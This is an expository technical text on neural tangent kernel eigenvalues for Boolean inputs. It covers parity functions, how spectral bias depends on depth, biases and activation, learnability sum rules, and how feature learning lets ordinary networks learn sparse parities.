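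## Which functions does the kernel favour on Boolean inputs?

A network in the kernel regime learns each eigenfunction of its kernel at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues show how easy each target is to learn. For inputs on the sphere, calculating the eigenvalues requires integrals against rapidly oscillating polynomials. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) works out the case where every input is a string of bits. The eigenfunctions are then products of bits, and each eigenvalue is a weighted sum of a few kernel values.

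### Parity functions

The Boolean cube is the set of all 2^d strings of d bits, where each bit is +1 or −1. For any set S of positions, the parity function χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x in those positions. It equals +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. Its degree is the number of positions in S. A single bit is a parity function of degree 1, and the constant function 1 is the parity of the empty set, with degree 0.

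The product of two different parities is another parity of degree at least 1, because any bit they share is squared and disappears. Every such parity is +1 on half the cube and −1 on the other half, so the product averages to zero and the two parities are orthogonal. There are 2^d of them, as many as there are strings, so every function on the cube is a sum of parities in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x), with f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)].

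This expansion is the Boolean version of a Fourier series, with degree corresponding to frequency. If a function takes only the values +1 and −1, its squared coefficients sum to 1.

The majority function on three bits, for example, outputs whichever value occurs at least twice. Its expansion is

maj(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

This expression equals ½(3 − 1) = 1 at (1, 1, 1) and ½(1 + 1) = 1 at (1, 1, −1). Each of the four coefficients has square ¼, so the degree-1 terms account for three quarters of the sum of squared coefficients and the degree-3 term accounts for one quarter.

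### Why every parity is an eigenfunction

The kernel of a fully connected network is computed recursively from the norms of the two inputs and their inner product. All strings in the cube have the same norm, so the kernel depends only on their overlap, x·y/d, which is the fraction of bits that agree minus the fraction that differ. It therefore has the form K(x, y) = Φ(x·y/d) for some function Φ of one variable. This holds for both the NTK and the NNGP kernel, at any depth.

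Yang and Salman prove that if all strings are equally likely, every parity is an eigenfunction of such a kernel, with an eigenvalue μ_k that depends only on the degree k. The proof is short:

1. Multiply x and y bit by bit and call the result z. Its bits are +1 where x and y agree and −1 where they differ, so the overlap is the average z̄ of the bits of z, and K(x, y) = Φ(z̄).
2. Since yᵢ² = 1, each bit of x is xᵢ = zᵢyᵢ. It follows that χ_S(x) = χ_S(z) χ_S(y).
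3. Hold y fixed and let x run through the cube. Then z runs through the cube too, because multiplying by y just flips a fixed set of bits. Averaging over x gives E[K(x, y) χ_S(x)] = χ_S(y) E[Φ(z̄) χ_S(z)], so the kernel only rescales χ_S.
4. The scaling factor is E[Φ(z̄) χ_S(z)]. Permuting the bits of z leaves z̄ unchanged, so two sets S of the same size give the same factor.

The parities span the 2^d-dimensional space of functions, so the only other eigenfunctions are combinations of parities that share an eigenvalue. Setting y = x in K(x, y) = Σ_S μ_|S| χ_S(x) χ_S(y), where |S| is the size of S, shows that the eigenvalues of all 2^d parities add up to Φ(1).

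### The eigenvalues for three bits

The two-layer ReLU kernel without biases has the values 2, 0.7056, 0.0389 and 0 at the four possible overlaps of three-bit strings. To average Φ(z̄)χ_S(z) over the eight strings z, we group them by their number of −1 bits. The last four columns give the sum of χ_S(z) over each group.

| Bits equal to −1 | Strings | Overlap | Θ | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
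|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.7056 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | −1/3 | 0.0389 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Multiplying each of these columns by the kernel values, adding up and dividing by 8 gives the eigenvalues:

- μ_0 = (2 + 3 × 0.7056 + 3 × 0.0389)/8 = 0.529
- μ_1 = (2 + 0.7056 − 0.0389)/8 = 0.333
- μ_2 = (2 − 0.7056 − 0.0389)/8 = 0.157
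- μ_3 = (2 − 3 × 0.7056 + 3 × 0.0389)/8 = 0

There are 1, 3, 3 and 1 parities of degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the eigenvalues sum to 0.529 + 3 × 0.333 + 3 × 0.157 + 0 = 2, which is Θ(1) as required. If a wide network trains on all eight strings with the loss averaged over them, its error along a single bit decays as e^(−0.333t). Its error along a product of two bits decays about half as fast, as e^(−0.157t), and its error along the product of all three bits never changes.

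### Why this network cannot learn three-bit parity

The zero is exact. Flipping every bit of a string changes the sign of x₁x₂x₃, so only the part of the kernel that changes sign with the overlap u can contribute to μ_3. For the two-layer kernel that part is

½[Θ(u) − Θ(−u)] = u,

since arccos u + arccos(−u) = π. It is a straight line, so it contributes to the single bits (μ_1 is exactly 1/3) and to nothing of higher odd degree. The same limitation applies at any finite width, because the odd part of a bias-free two-layer ReLU network is linear in its inputs. The linear function closest to x₁x₂x₃ on the cube is zero, so a wide network trained on all eight labels ends up with an output of zero everywhere.

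When trained on majority, the same network learns ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). It outputs 1.5 when all three bits are +1 and 0.5 when exactly two are, so its squared error is ¼ on every string. A classifier that used only the sign of the output would still be right on all eight strings.

In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues proved the corresponding result on the circle and the sphere. They also tested it by training networks with 4,000 hidden neurons on 1,001 points of a circle, labelled with a wave of a single frequency. Training made no significant progress on odd frequencies from 3 upwards.

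Adding either biases or a second hidden layer removes the restriction. If each hidden neuron has a trainable bias that starts at zero, the bias acts like the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, and training it adds κ̇(u) = ½ + arcsin(u)/π to the kernel. The power series of arcsin(u) contains every odd power of u, so all odd degrees get a positive eigenvalue. The extra input can also be treated as a fourth bit that always equals +1. Three-bit parity then equals the product of all four bits, which has even degree.

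A second hidden layer also works, because the activation vectors it receives for x and −x are not negatives of each other. The table compares the three kernels, with the last computed using the recursion.

| Degree | Number of parities | One hidden layer, no biases | One hidden layer, trained biases | Two hidden layers, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.529 | 1.029 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.485 | 0.417 |
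| 2 | 3 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.226 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.090 |
| Total over all parities | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Three-bit parity is now learnable but still slow to learn. Its error decays 23 times more slowly than a constant error in the network with biases, and 11 times more slowly in the deeper network.

These small cases agree with results on the sphere. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) points out that biases make a shallow ReLU network a universal approximator, able to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (2022) shows that, at high degrees, the coefficients of a bias-free kernel with two hidden layers are at least of the same order as those of a one-hidden-layer kernel with biases. The experiments in *Frequency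 Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) also suggest that deep networks are universal without biases. When Basri and colleagues added biases to their two-layer networks, the networks also learned the odd frequencies, and training time grew with frequency k as k^1.94, close to the predicted k².

### Lower degrees never have smaller eigenvalues, within even and within odd

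In all three columns the eigenvalues fall as the degree rises. Yang and Salman prove a weaker statement that holds for the NTK and the NNGP kernel of every fully connected network, whatever its activation function, depth and variances:

μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ … and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ …

The theorem compares eigenvalues only between degrees of the same parity, so it does not compare μ_0 with μ_1. It also allows all the eigenvalues in a chain to be equal.

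The kernel's power series, Φ(c) = a₀ + a₁c + a₂c² + …, has no negative coefficients, because each layer of the recursion only adds, multiplies and composes series of this kind. The ordering therefore holds for Φ if it holds for each power c^t. Expanding z̄^t gives an average over all sequences of t positions drawn from the d available, with repeats allowed, where each sequence contributes the product of the bits at its positions. After multiplying by χ_S and averaging over z, a sequence contributes 1 if it hits every position in S an odd number of times and every other position an even number of times, and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalue of c^t at degree k is thus the probability that t random draws meet this condition.

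Compare S with a larger set that also contains two positions outside S, a and b. The draws count towards S only if they hit a and b an even number of times each, and towards the larger set only if they hit each an odd number of times. If the draws hit the pair a positive even number of times in total, these two outcomes are equally likely. The only difference comes from draws that miss both a and b, which can count only towards S. So the probability for S is at least as large as the probability for the larger set. Yang and Salman reach the same inequality by induction on the number of bits.

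The draws also explain why each power of c contributes only to degrees of the same parity. If k positions are each hit an odd number of times and all others an even number of times, the total number of draws is even when k is even and odd when k is odd. The bias-free two-layer ReLU kernel has only one odd power, the linear one, so μ_k is zero for k = 3, 5, 7 and so on. If a bias-free network instead uses the activation function erf, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, its kernel contains only odd powers and μ_k is zero for every even k. This includes μ_0, so the network cannot learn a constant.

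### How the eigenvalues shrink as strings get longer

For long strings, the same argument gives the size of μ_k. Hitting each of k positions an odd number of times takes at least k draws, and exactly k draws do so with probability k!/d^k. Larger numbers of draws contribute less by at least a factor of order 1/d, so μ_k is close to k!a_k/d^k. Yang and Salman prove that d^k μ_k converges to k!a_k, the k-th derivative of Φ at zero, as d grows with k fixed. They prove the same limit for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and for inputs with independent standard normal entries.

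There are about d^k/k! parities of degree k, so their eigenvalues together approach a_k. The total for each degree stays roughly constant as the strings get longer, but more and more functions share it. The bias-free two-layer ReLU kernel has the series

Θ(u) = 1/π + u + (3/2π)u² + (5/24π)u⁴ + …

and for 128-bit strings its eigenvalues are approximately as follows.

| Degree | Number of parities | Eigenvalue of each | Share of the total |
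|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 1 | 128 | 0.0078 | 50% |
| 2 | 8,128 | 0.000059 | 24% |
| 3 | 341,376 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 10,668,000 | 0.000000006 | 3% |

A wide network of this kind takes about 41 times as long to learn a single bit as to learn a constant, about 5,500 times as long to learn a product of two bits, and about 50 million times as long to learn a product of four bits. High-degree functions also take many more examples to learn, for the same reason.

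### Fractional variance

Yang and Salman call the last column of the table the fractional variance. For degree k it is

(number of parities of degree k) × μ_k / Φ(1).

If we draw a random function from a Gaussian process with the kernel as its covariance, the fractional variance of degree k is the expected share of the function's squared size that lies in degree k. For the NNGP kernel, such a function is the output of a wide network before training. Dividing by the total variance lets us compare kernels of different overall size, since multiplying a kernel by a constant has the same effect on training as changing the learning rate.

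Fractional variance is used to predict which of several networks will best learn a target of a given degree. It is unsuitable for comparing degrees within one network. For example, the 128 single-bit functions in the table together have three times the constant function's share of the variance, but each is much slower to learn because that share is divided among them.

The prediction is also only a heuristic. In Yang and Salman's experiments on 128-bit strings, networks with a larger fractional variance at the target's degree generally had lower error on new strings. But the relation seemed to change with the target's degree and the choice of layers to train, and they leave a better measure to future work.

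### Is a bias towards simple functions universal?

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran an experiment suggesting that neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. They drew random weights for many ReLU networks, reduced each output to its sign, and found that a few simple Boolean functions came up far more often than the rest. Yang and Salman repeated this on seven-bit strings, using both ReLU and erf networks and different variances for the weights and biases. For each setting, they drew 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 40 neurons.

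There are 2^128 Boolean functions on seven bits, about 3 × 10^38, so uniform sampling would almost never produce the same function twice in 10,000 draws. With ReLU, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the networks. With erf, repeats became rarer as the weight variance increased, and at a variance of 4 no function occurred more than once.

The eigenvalues of the NNGP kernel explain both results. For the ReLU network with weight and bias variances of 2, the constant function accounts for more than 80% of the variance, so a typical random network is nearly constant, and taking the sign removes most of the remaining variation. For the erf network without biases, most of the variance is in degree 1. Seven degree-1 functions share that variance, so the same sign pattern rarely comes up twice. Raising the weight variance spreads this variance more evenly over the odd degrees.

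Extreme settings remove the preference. In an erf network with 32 layers, weight variance 4 and no biases, all the odd-degree eigenvalues are practically equal. By the recursion for erf, each layer multiplies a small correlation between two inputs by about 0.85, so after 32 layers only identical or opposite input strings still have clearly correlated outputs. A kernel that is zero at all other overlaps gives every odd parity the same eigenvalue. The signs of such a network's outputs form a function drawn uniformly at random from all odd functions, which are those that change sign when every bit flips.

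Valle-Pérez and his co-authors had encoded bits as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. This amounts to adding a bias at the input and reducing the variance of the first layer's weights, so it should strengthen the preference for low degrees. Yang and Salman reran the experiment with these inputs and found the same pattern, which again disappeared in deep erf networks with large weights.

So ReLU networks and some erf networks are strongly biased towards simple functions, but neural networks in general are not. The ordering theorem still limits how far any fully connected network can favour complex functions over simple ones. Deep erf networks can treat x₁ and the product of all seven bits equally, but no choice of activation function or variances makes the product easier than x₁. These experiments only sampled untrained networks, but they are relevant to training because the same kind of eigenvalues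 appears in the training equation.

The parity of all d bits is therefore a worst case. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) uses the ordering theorem to show that, when d is odd, kernel regression with any rotation-invariant kernel learns this parity no better than any other parity of odd degree. (A rotation-invariant kernel doesn't change when both inputs are rotated together. The NTK of every fully connected network has this property.) How poorly a network learns the parity depends on its activation function. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) chooses a sharply peaked odd kernel to suit the parity problem, then derives a sinusoidal activation function that produces it. A network with one hidden layer and this activation function did much better on parity than a deep ReLU network. The kernel helps because regression with it predicts the opposite of x's label at −x, which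 is correct for parity on an odd number of bits.

### Depth and the choice of layers to train

Yang and Salman computed the eigenvalues of ReLU and erf kernels on 128-bit strings for networks with 1 to 128 hidden layers and many choices of variance. For each degree k, the depth that maximised its fractional variance increased with k. For erf, this pattern held separately for even and odd degrees. The effect was much stronger for erf than for ReLU.

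The power series shows the start of this trend. The table lists the shares, rounded to whole percentages, that the four simplest ReLU kernels without biases approach as the strings get longer.

| Kernel | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP, one hidden layer | 32% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| NNGP, two hidden layers | 49% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| NTK, one hidden layer | 16% | 50% | 24% | 10% |
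| NTK, two hidden layers | 23% | 32% | 21% | 25% |

A second hidden layer more than doubles the share of the higher degrees in both kernels. It also raises the share of the constant function, because ReLU activations are never negative and so each layer makes the activation vectors of different strings more alike. In the NNGP kernel, the constant's share reaches 60% with a third layer and approaches 100% as more are added. Too much depth is therefore harmful even when training is not a problem.

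The test of this prediction used ReLU networks of width 1,000 with 0 to 10 hidden layers and no biases. Each target was a random combination of ten parities of the same degree, between 0 and 3. Training ran for 100,000 steps on fresh batches of 1,000 strings, with 100 random starts for each setting. As predicted, the depth with the lowest error on new strings increased with the degree of the target. The same held for inputs from the sphere and from a normal distribution. At higher degrees, the error was large at every depth and varied too much between runs to show a trend.

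The experiment trained only the last layer, so the hidden layers kept their random weights and learned no features, although Yang and Salman summarise the result as "Deeper networks learn more complex features". The result is good evidence for the NNGP kernel's predictions about depth. For networks in which every layer trains, the evidence comes from a less controlled test on images. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best depth was 1 when only the last layer was trained and about 5 when all layers were trained, and test error rose steadily on either side.

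Depth also matters less at very high degrees than these results suggest. Bietti and Bach show that on a sphere of fixed dimension, the eigenvalues of deep and shallow ReLU kernels fall as the same power of the degree, except at the odd degrees where the shallow kernel's eigenvalues vanish. Depth otherwise changes only the constant in front of the power. Yang and Salman study low degrees in high dimension, where the constants determine which of two networks does better.

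The table of shares also compares training all layers (the NTK) with training only the last (the NNGP kernel). At the same depth, the NTK gives more weight to higher degrees and less to the constant function. This suggests that training all layers should help with complex targets and hurt with the simplest ones. Yang and Salman compared the two methods for ReLU and erf networks with 1 to 5 hidden layers, on targets of degree 0 to 6, with one random start per setting. Training only the last layer was meaningfully better only for constant targets. The prediction was partly wrong for erf networks. In some settings the NNGP kernel had the larger fractional variance at degree 1 or above, but training all layers was still no worse.

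### Predicting the largest usable learning rate

The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, also limits the learning rate. The limit is 1/λ_max instead of 2/λ_max because Yang and Salman leave the factor ½ out of the loss. By the ordering theorem, λ_max on the cube is either μ_0 or μ_1. For long strings, μ_0 is close to Φ(0) and μ_1 is of order 1/d, so the predicted limit is 1/Φ(0) unless Φ(0) is zero. For the bias-free two-layer ReLU kernel, Φ(0) = 1/π, so the limit is about 3.1.

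They checked the formula by searching for the highest learning rate at which 1,000 steps of training did not diverge. The networks had width 1,000 and between 1 and 16 hidden layers. The inputs were 128-bit strings, points from the sphere and the normal distribution, and images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They centred the images by subtracting the average image, then scaled each one to the same length. When only the last layer was trained, the prediction was highly accurate on all five kinds of input. It works on images too because the formula needs only the largest eigenvalue. Overlaps between centred images average about zero, as they do between random strings, so the kernel value between two typical images is close to Φ(0).

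With all layers trained, the predicted maximum learning rate correlated well with the measured one but was usually too low, particularly for deep networks. A network of finite width can leave the kernel regime at a high learning rate and still train successfully. Yang and Salman conclude that half the predicted rate should always be safe. The predictions were less accurate with other image preprocessing, and least accurate for ReLU networks on versions of CIFAR-10 reduced to 128 principal components.

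### Assumptions behind the Boolean results

The third step of the proof that parities are eigenfunctions requires uniformly distributed inputs, so that z is uniform over the cube. If some strings are more likely than others, the parities generally stop being eigenfunctions. In the extreme case where two bits always agree, their product equals 1 on every input that occurs, so this degree-2 parity is indistinguishable from the constant function.

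The last step of the proof requires a fully connected network, in which all bit positions are interchangeable. In a convolutional network, the kernel depends on which bits agree as well as how many, so a product of two neighbouring bits can have a different eigenvalue from a product of two distant ones.

Degree is only one measure of simplicity, and Yang and Salman describe it as imperfect. The parity of all d bits has the highest possible degree, although its definition takes one line. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) instead uses entropy, which is low when a function gives the same output on nearly all inputs. A function that returns one of its input bits has maximum entropy, because it is +1 on exactly half the cube, but by degree it is the simplest function after the constants. A function that is +1 only when all seven bits are +1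 is simple by both measures. It is almost constant, so its entropy is low, and 97% of its squared size lies in degree 0, even though its expansion contains all 128 parities.

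## How many examples does a function need, and do real networks need as many?

A kernel's eigenvalues determine how fast a wide network fits each part of its target and how much of the target it can recover from a limited sample. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon and colleagues measure this recovery with a quantity they call learnability and use it to derive a strict limit on what any fixed kernel can learn from n examples. Ordinary networks can exceed that limit on some functions by changing their kernel.

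### Learnability and its sum rule

Take a target function f with E[f(x)²] = 1, as every parity has. Train a network in the kernel regime to the end on n random inputs labelled by f, starting from an output of zero, and let f̂ be the result. The learnability of f is

L(f) = E[f(x) f̂(x)],

where the average runs over new inputs x and over random training sets. It equals 1 if the network recovers f exactly, and 0 if f̂ has no component along f on average. For an eigenfunction it always lies between 0 and 1, and gives the expected share of the function that the network recovers. The expected squared error is at least (1 − L)², because f̂ falls short by 1 − L along f alone.

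With a single training input x₁, kernel regression predicts f̂(x) = K(x, x₁) f(x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). If f is a parity with eigenvalue μ, averaging f(x)K(x, x₁) over x gives μf(x₁). Since f(x₁)² = 1, the learnability is μ/K(x₁, x₁). The eigenvalues of all parities add up to K(x₁, x₁), so their learnabilities add up to 1.

In general they add up to n. The proof starts with any complete set of orthogonal functions f₁, f₂, …, each with average square 1, and a fixed set of training inputs.

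1. Trained on labels from f_j, kernel regression predicts f̂_j(x) = Σ K(x, x_a)(H⁻¹)_ab f_j(x_b), where the sum is over all pairs of training inputs a and b.
2. Multiply by f_j(x), average over x and add over all j. The total is Σ (H⁻¹)_ab G_ab, with G_ab = Σ_j E[K(x, x_a) f_j(x)] f_j(x_b).
3. The average E[K(x, x_a) f_j(x)] is the coefficient of f_j when we expand the function K(·, x_a) in the chosen set. G_ab is therefore this expansion evaluated at x_b, which is K(x_b, x_a), the matrix entry H_ab.
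4. The total is Σ (H⁻¹)_ab H_ab, the trace of H⁻¹H, which is n.

The result is exact for every training set, except that it becomes an upper limit if some eigenvalues of H are zero or if a ridge penalty prevents a perfect fit by replacing H⁻¹ with (H + δI)⁻¹ for some positive δ. So no choice of depth or activation function gives a kernel that learns everything well from few examples, because the functions share only n units of learnability. Raising one eigenvalue never raises the learnability of any other eigenfunction.

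The distribution is approximately

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

where λ_i is the eigenvalue and κ is the positive number that makes the learnabilities sum to n. (A ridge penalty adds a term δ/κ to that sum.) As n grows, κ falls. A network recovers most of an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is well above κ, half of one whose eigenvalue equals κ, and little of one whose eigenvalue is well below it. Each further example mostly benefits the half-learned functions, because learnability grows in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i).

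Unlike the sum rule, this formula is not a theorem. Its derivation treats the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs as independent normal random variables. The table compares the formula with the exact result for one example, the two-layer ReLU kernel with trained biases on three-bit strings.

| Degree | Parities | Eigenvalue | L from 1 example, exact | L from 1 example, formula | L from 4 examples, formula |
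|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.029 | 0.343 | 0.298 | 0.796 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.485 | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.157 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.373 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.142 |

The formula is already roughly right for a single example, where an approximation of this kind should be at its worst.

Learnabilities also give the test error. If the target is Σ v_i φ_i, with eigenfunctions φ_i and noise of variance ε² in the labels, the expected squared error on new noisy labels is

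[n/(n − Σ L_i²)] × [Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + ε²].

The first factor is greater than 1 and measures overfitting. Because of it, training on a few examples can increase the error. In the three-bit case, a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1 on the parity of all three bits. After training on one string, its error rises to 1.18 because it fits most of the label with simpler functions.

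### Do finite networks share out learnability as predicted?

The experiments in *The Eigenlearning Framework* used all 256 strings of eight bits. Networks with four hidden ReLU layers of width 500 learned parities of several degrees from training sets of different sizes, with 30 random trials per setting. Simon and colleagues subtracted each network's initial output, which removes the seed part. Learnability and test error closely matched the formulas, and they also matched on a circle, on a sphere and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

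Simon and colleagues tested networks of width 20 and above. The predictions remained informative down to width 50, far narrower than the proofs about the kernel regime require, and at every width the networks learned lower-degree functions better. But the networks used the NTK parametrisation, and the agreement worsened at higher learning rates, so the conditions favoured the theory. There were also only 256 strings, so efficient and inefficient learners could not differ much in how many examples they needed.

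### Parities on thirty bits

The separation is large for longer strings. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, and so 4,060 parities of degree 3. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all bit positions alike, so each of these parities has the same learnability. Since they share at most n units,

L ≤ n/4060.

Twenty examples give a learnability of at most 0.005. The network needs at least 2,030 examples to bring the expected squared error below 0.25, and at least 3,654 to bring it below 0.01.

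Identifying one of the 4,060 candidates takes only log₂ 4060 ≈ 12 bits of information, and each label supplies at most one. A program that checks every candidate against 20 random examples would almost always find the target, because the chance that any wrong candidate agrees with all 20 labels is below 0.4%. The kernel cannot use the fact that only one of the 4,060 is present, so it learns each candidate as it would if the others could be present too.

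Actual kernels do much worse than the bound because much of their learnability goes to parities of degrees other than 3. For the two-layer ReLU kernel with trained biases, the formula gives each degree-3 parity a learnability of about 0.12 with 4,060 examples. Reaching one half takes about 24,000 examples. At that point, about 2,000 units of learnability go to degree 3 and fewer than 500 to lower degrees, while the remaining 21,500 or so are spread over roughly a billion parities of higher degree.

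For a fixed degree k there are about d^k/k! parities, so the number of examples has to grow as d^k. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a sharp version of this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. If the number of examples n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), and not too close to either, kernel regression matches the best degree-k polynomial approximation to the target. No method based on a rotation-invariant kernel does better, so extra depth doesn't help in the kernel regime. This result holds for each individual target, whereas earlier bounds applied to the worst function in some large class and left open the possibility that most targets were easier.

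Ghorbani and colleagues found the same kind of staircase in the number of neurons. Even with unlimited data, a linearised two-layer network with between d^k and d^(k+1) neurons can fit only polynomials of degree up to k + 1 when its first layer is trained. In their simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, such a model fit the cubic function Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ) no better than a constant did. A true two-layer network can represent that function well with a number of neurons proportional to d. They demonstrated this by setting the first-layer weights by hand to point along the coordinate axes, which shows that good weights exist but not that gradient descent finds them.

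### Ordinary networks learn sparse parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested gradient descent on parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits within strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits. They used 15 kinds of network, including two-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, and single neurons with oscillating activation functions. Each training step used a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 random strings.

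For every tested combination of network, batch size, loss and type of random initialisation, at least 5 of 25 runs at some learning rate reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also succeeded, though less reliably with small batches. In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The networks even learned parities of three bits out of 50 when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, so they were not imitating Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method that solves the noiseless problem from about d examples but fails with noise.

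The experiments are good evidence against a fixed kernel, mainly because the networks are so narrow. Training on fresh batches can use millions of examples, far more than the 24,000 that the kernel formula requires, so the number of examples alone doesn't rule out a kernel. But a two-layer network of width 10 on 30 bits has just 320 parameters, so its linearised version can produce only functions in a 320-dimensional space. By the same kind of counting as in the sum rule, that space contains on average at most 320/4060, or 8%, of the squared size of a degree-3 parity, however many examples there are, while the real network reaches 100%. Barak and colleagues give a related theorem for classification, which shows that fixed features need either very many dimensions or very large weights to cover all sparse parities.

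With suitable weight decay, a network of width 100 trained repeatedly on a fixed training set, sometimes much smaller than d^k, first fitted the training labels without improving on new strings. It learned the parity only much later, a pattern known as grokking.

### Early gradients single out the relevant bits

Barak and colleagues explain these successes with the first gradient step. Take a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, and a loss of −y f(x), which rewards outputs that agree in sign with the label. The neuron is active when the bits sum to zero or more. For the target χ_S, a step with learning rate η therefore changes the weight on bit i by

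η E[χ_S(x) xᵢ m(x)],

where m(x) is 1 if the sum of the bits is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If i is in S, the factor xᵢ cancels that bit, and χ_S(x)xᵢ is a parity of degree k − 1. If i is not in S, it is a parity of degree k + 1. The step thus compares coefficients of m at two different degrees, and m is just the majority function rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

For five bits, majority has coefficient 3/8 on each single bit and −1/8 on each product of three. If the target is x₁x₂, the step raises the weights on bits 1 and 2 by 3η/16 and lowers the other three by η/16. For 31 bits and the same target, the relevant weights move 29 times as far as the others. For a product of k out of d bits, the gap between the changes in the relevant and irrelevant weights is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). An average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n, so detecting the gap takes about d^(k−1) examples.

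This movement changes the kernel. When the weights on the bits in S dominate, the activations of the hidden neurons depend almost entirely on those k bits. The part of the empirical NTK that comes from the output layer then has nearly the same values for any two strings that agree on S. There are only 2^k independent functions of k given bits, which is eight for k = 3. The n units of learnability are now divided among eight functions instead of a billion, so once the network has found S, which is the harder part, a few dozen examples are enough to fit the output layer.

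Several observations rule out the possibility that gradient descent finds S by luck. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no early successes, although random search would have produced many. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and hardly on which training examples were used. Very wide networks did not learn proportionally faster, as they would if each neuron were an independent guess. The weights on the relevant bits also grew steadily while accuracy stayed at chance.

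The proof for standard two-layer networks is narrower than the experiments. It covers only parities of even degree, weights initialized to random signs, and batches of order d^k, which are large enough for one step to reveal S. Networks trained on one example at a time also learn, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### How much does feature learning save?

Feature learning reduces the number of examples needed to learn a sparse parity by about a factor of d. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Kou and colleagues that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns a parity of degree k from about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For 30 bits and degree 3, that is about 900 examples, ignoring constants, compared with d³ = 27,000 for a kernel. An exhaustive search needs only about 20. Any method that learns from noisy gradients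 needs a number of computational steps that grows as d raised to a power proportional to k, so feature learning cannot remove all of the difference.

Targets that also contain low-degree terms are easier to learn than a pure parity, which has none. In the gradient formula, a term x₁ in the target moves the weight on bit 1 by an amount that does not shrink with d, which reveals that bit almost immediately. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports earlier work on polynomials that depend on only a few directions of the input, where the number of examples a two-layer network needs grows with d at a rate that does not increase with the polynomial's degree.

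Nichani, Bai and Lee (2022), in *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime*, analyse a small step out of the kernel regime. They expand the output of a two-layer network with N neurons to second order in the movement wⱼ of each neuron's weights from its starting value vⱼ:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ′(vⱼ·x)(wⱼ·x) + (1/(2√N)) Σⱼ aⱼ σ″(vⱼ·x)(wⱼ·x)².

In the kernel regime, each neuron's movement wⱼ has size about N^(−1/2), and the quadratic term vanishes as N grows. If each neuron moves further, by about N^(−1/4), the quadratic term can reach order one, but the linear term could grow as large as N^(1/4) and ruin the predictions. The neurons therefore have to move in directions where their linear effects cancel. Nichani and colleagues show that such directions exist, and add penalties to the loss that steer training towards them.

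Their theorem concerns inputs on the sphere and targets with two parts, an arbitrary polynomial of degree k and a sum of a few terms of the form (β·x)^(k+1), where each β is a direction. The network learns such a target from about d^k examples, whereas the NTK needs d^(k+1). The product of three coordinates qualifies as the second part with k = 2, because

24x₁x₂x₃ = (x₁+x₂+x₃)³ − (x₁+x₂−x₃)³ − (x₁−x₂+x₃)³ − (−x₁+x₂+x₃)³.

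The proof shows what networks can do more than what they do in practice, because it relies on the special penalties and one of its lemmas requires a width of order d^(10k), about 10²⁹ for d = 30 and k = 2. Nichani and colleagues also point out that the NTK is already worst-case optimal for polynomials with no sparse structure, so a fixed kernel needs more examples than necessary only if the target has structure that the kernel does not use.

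### High-degree parities and the initial weights

At the other extreme is the parity of all d bits. It is the only parity of degree d, so there is no need to search for the relevant bits. But when d is odd, it is the hardest to learn of the 2^(d−1) parities of odd degree. The sum rule therefore limits its learnability to n/2^(d−1), as *The Eigenlearning Framework* points out. For 31 bits, the network needs at least 500 million examples to bring the squared error below 0.25.

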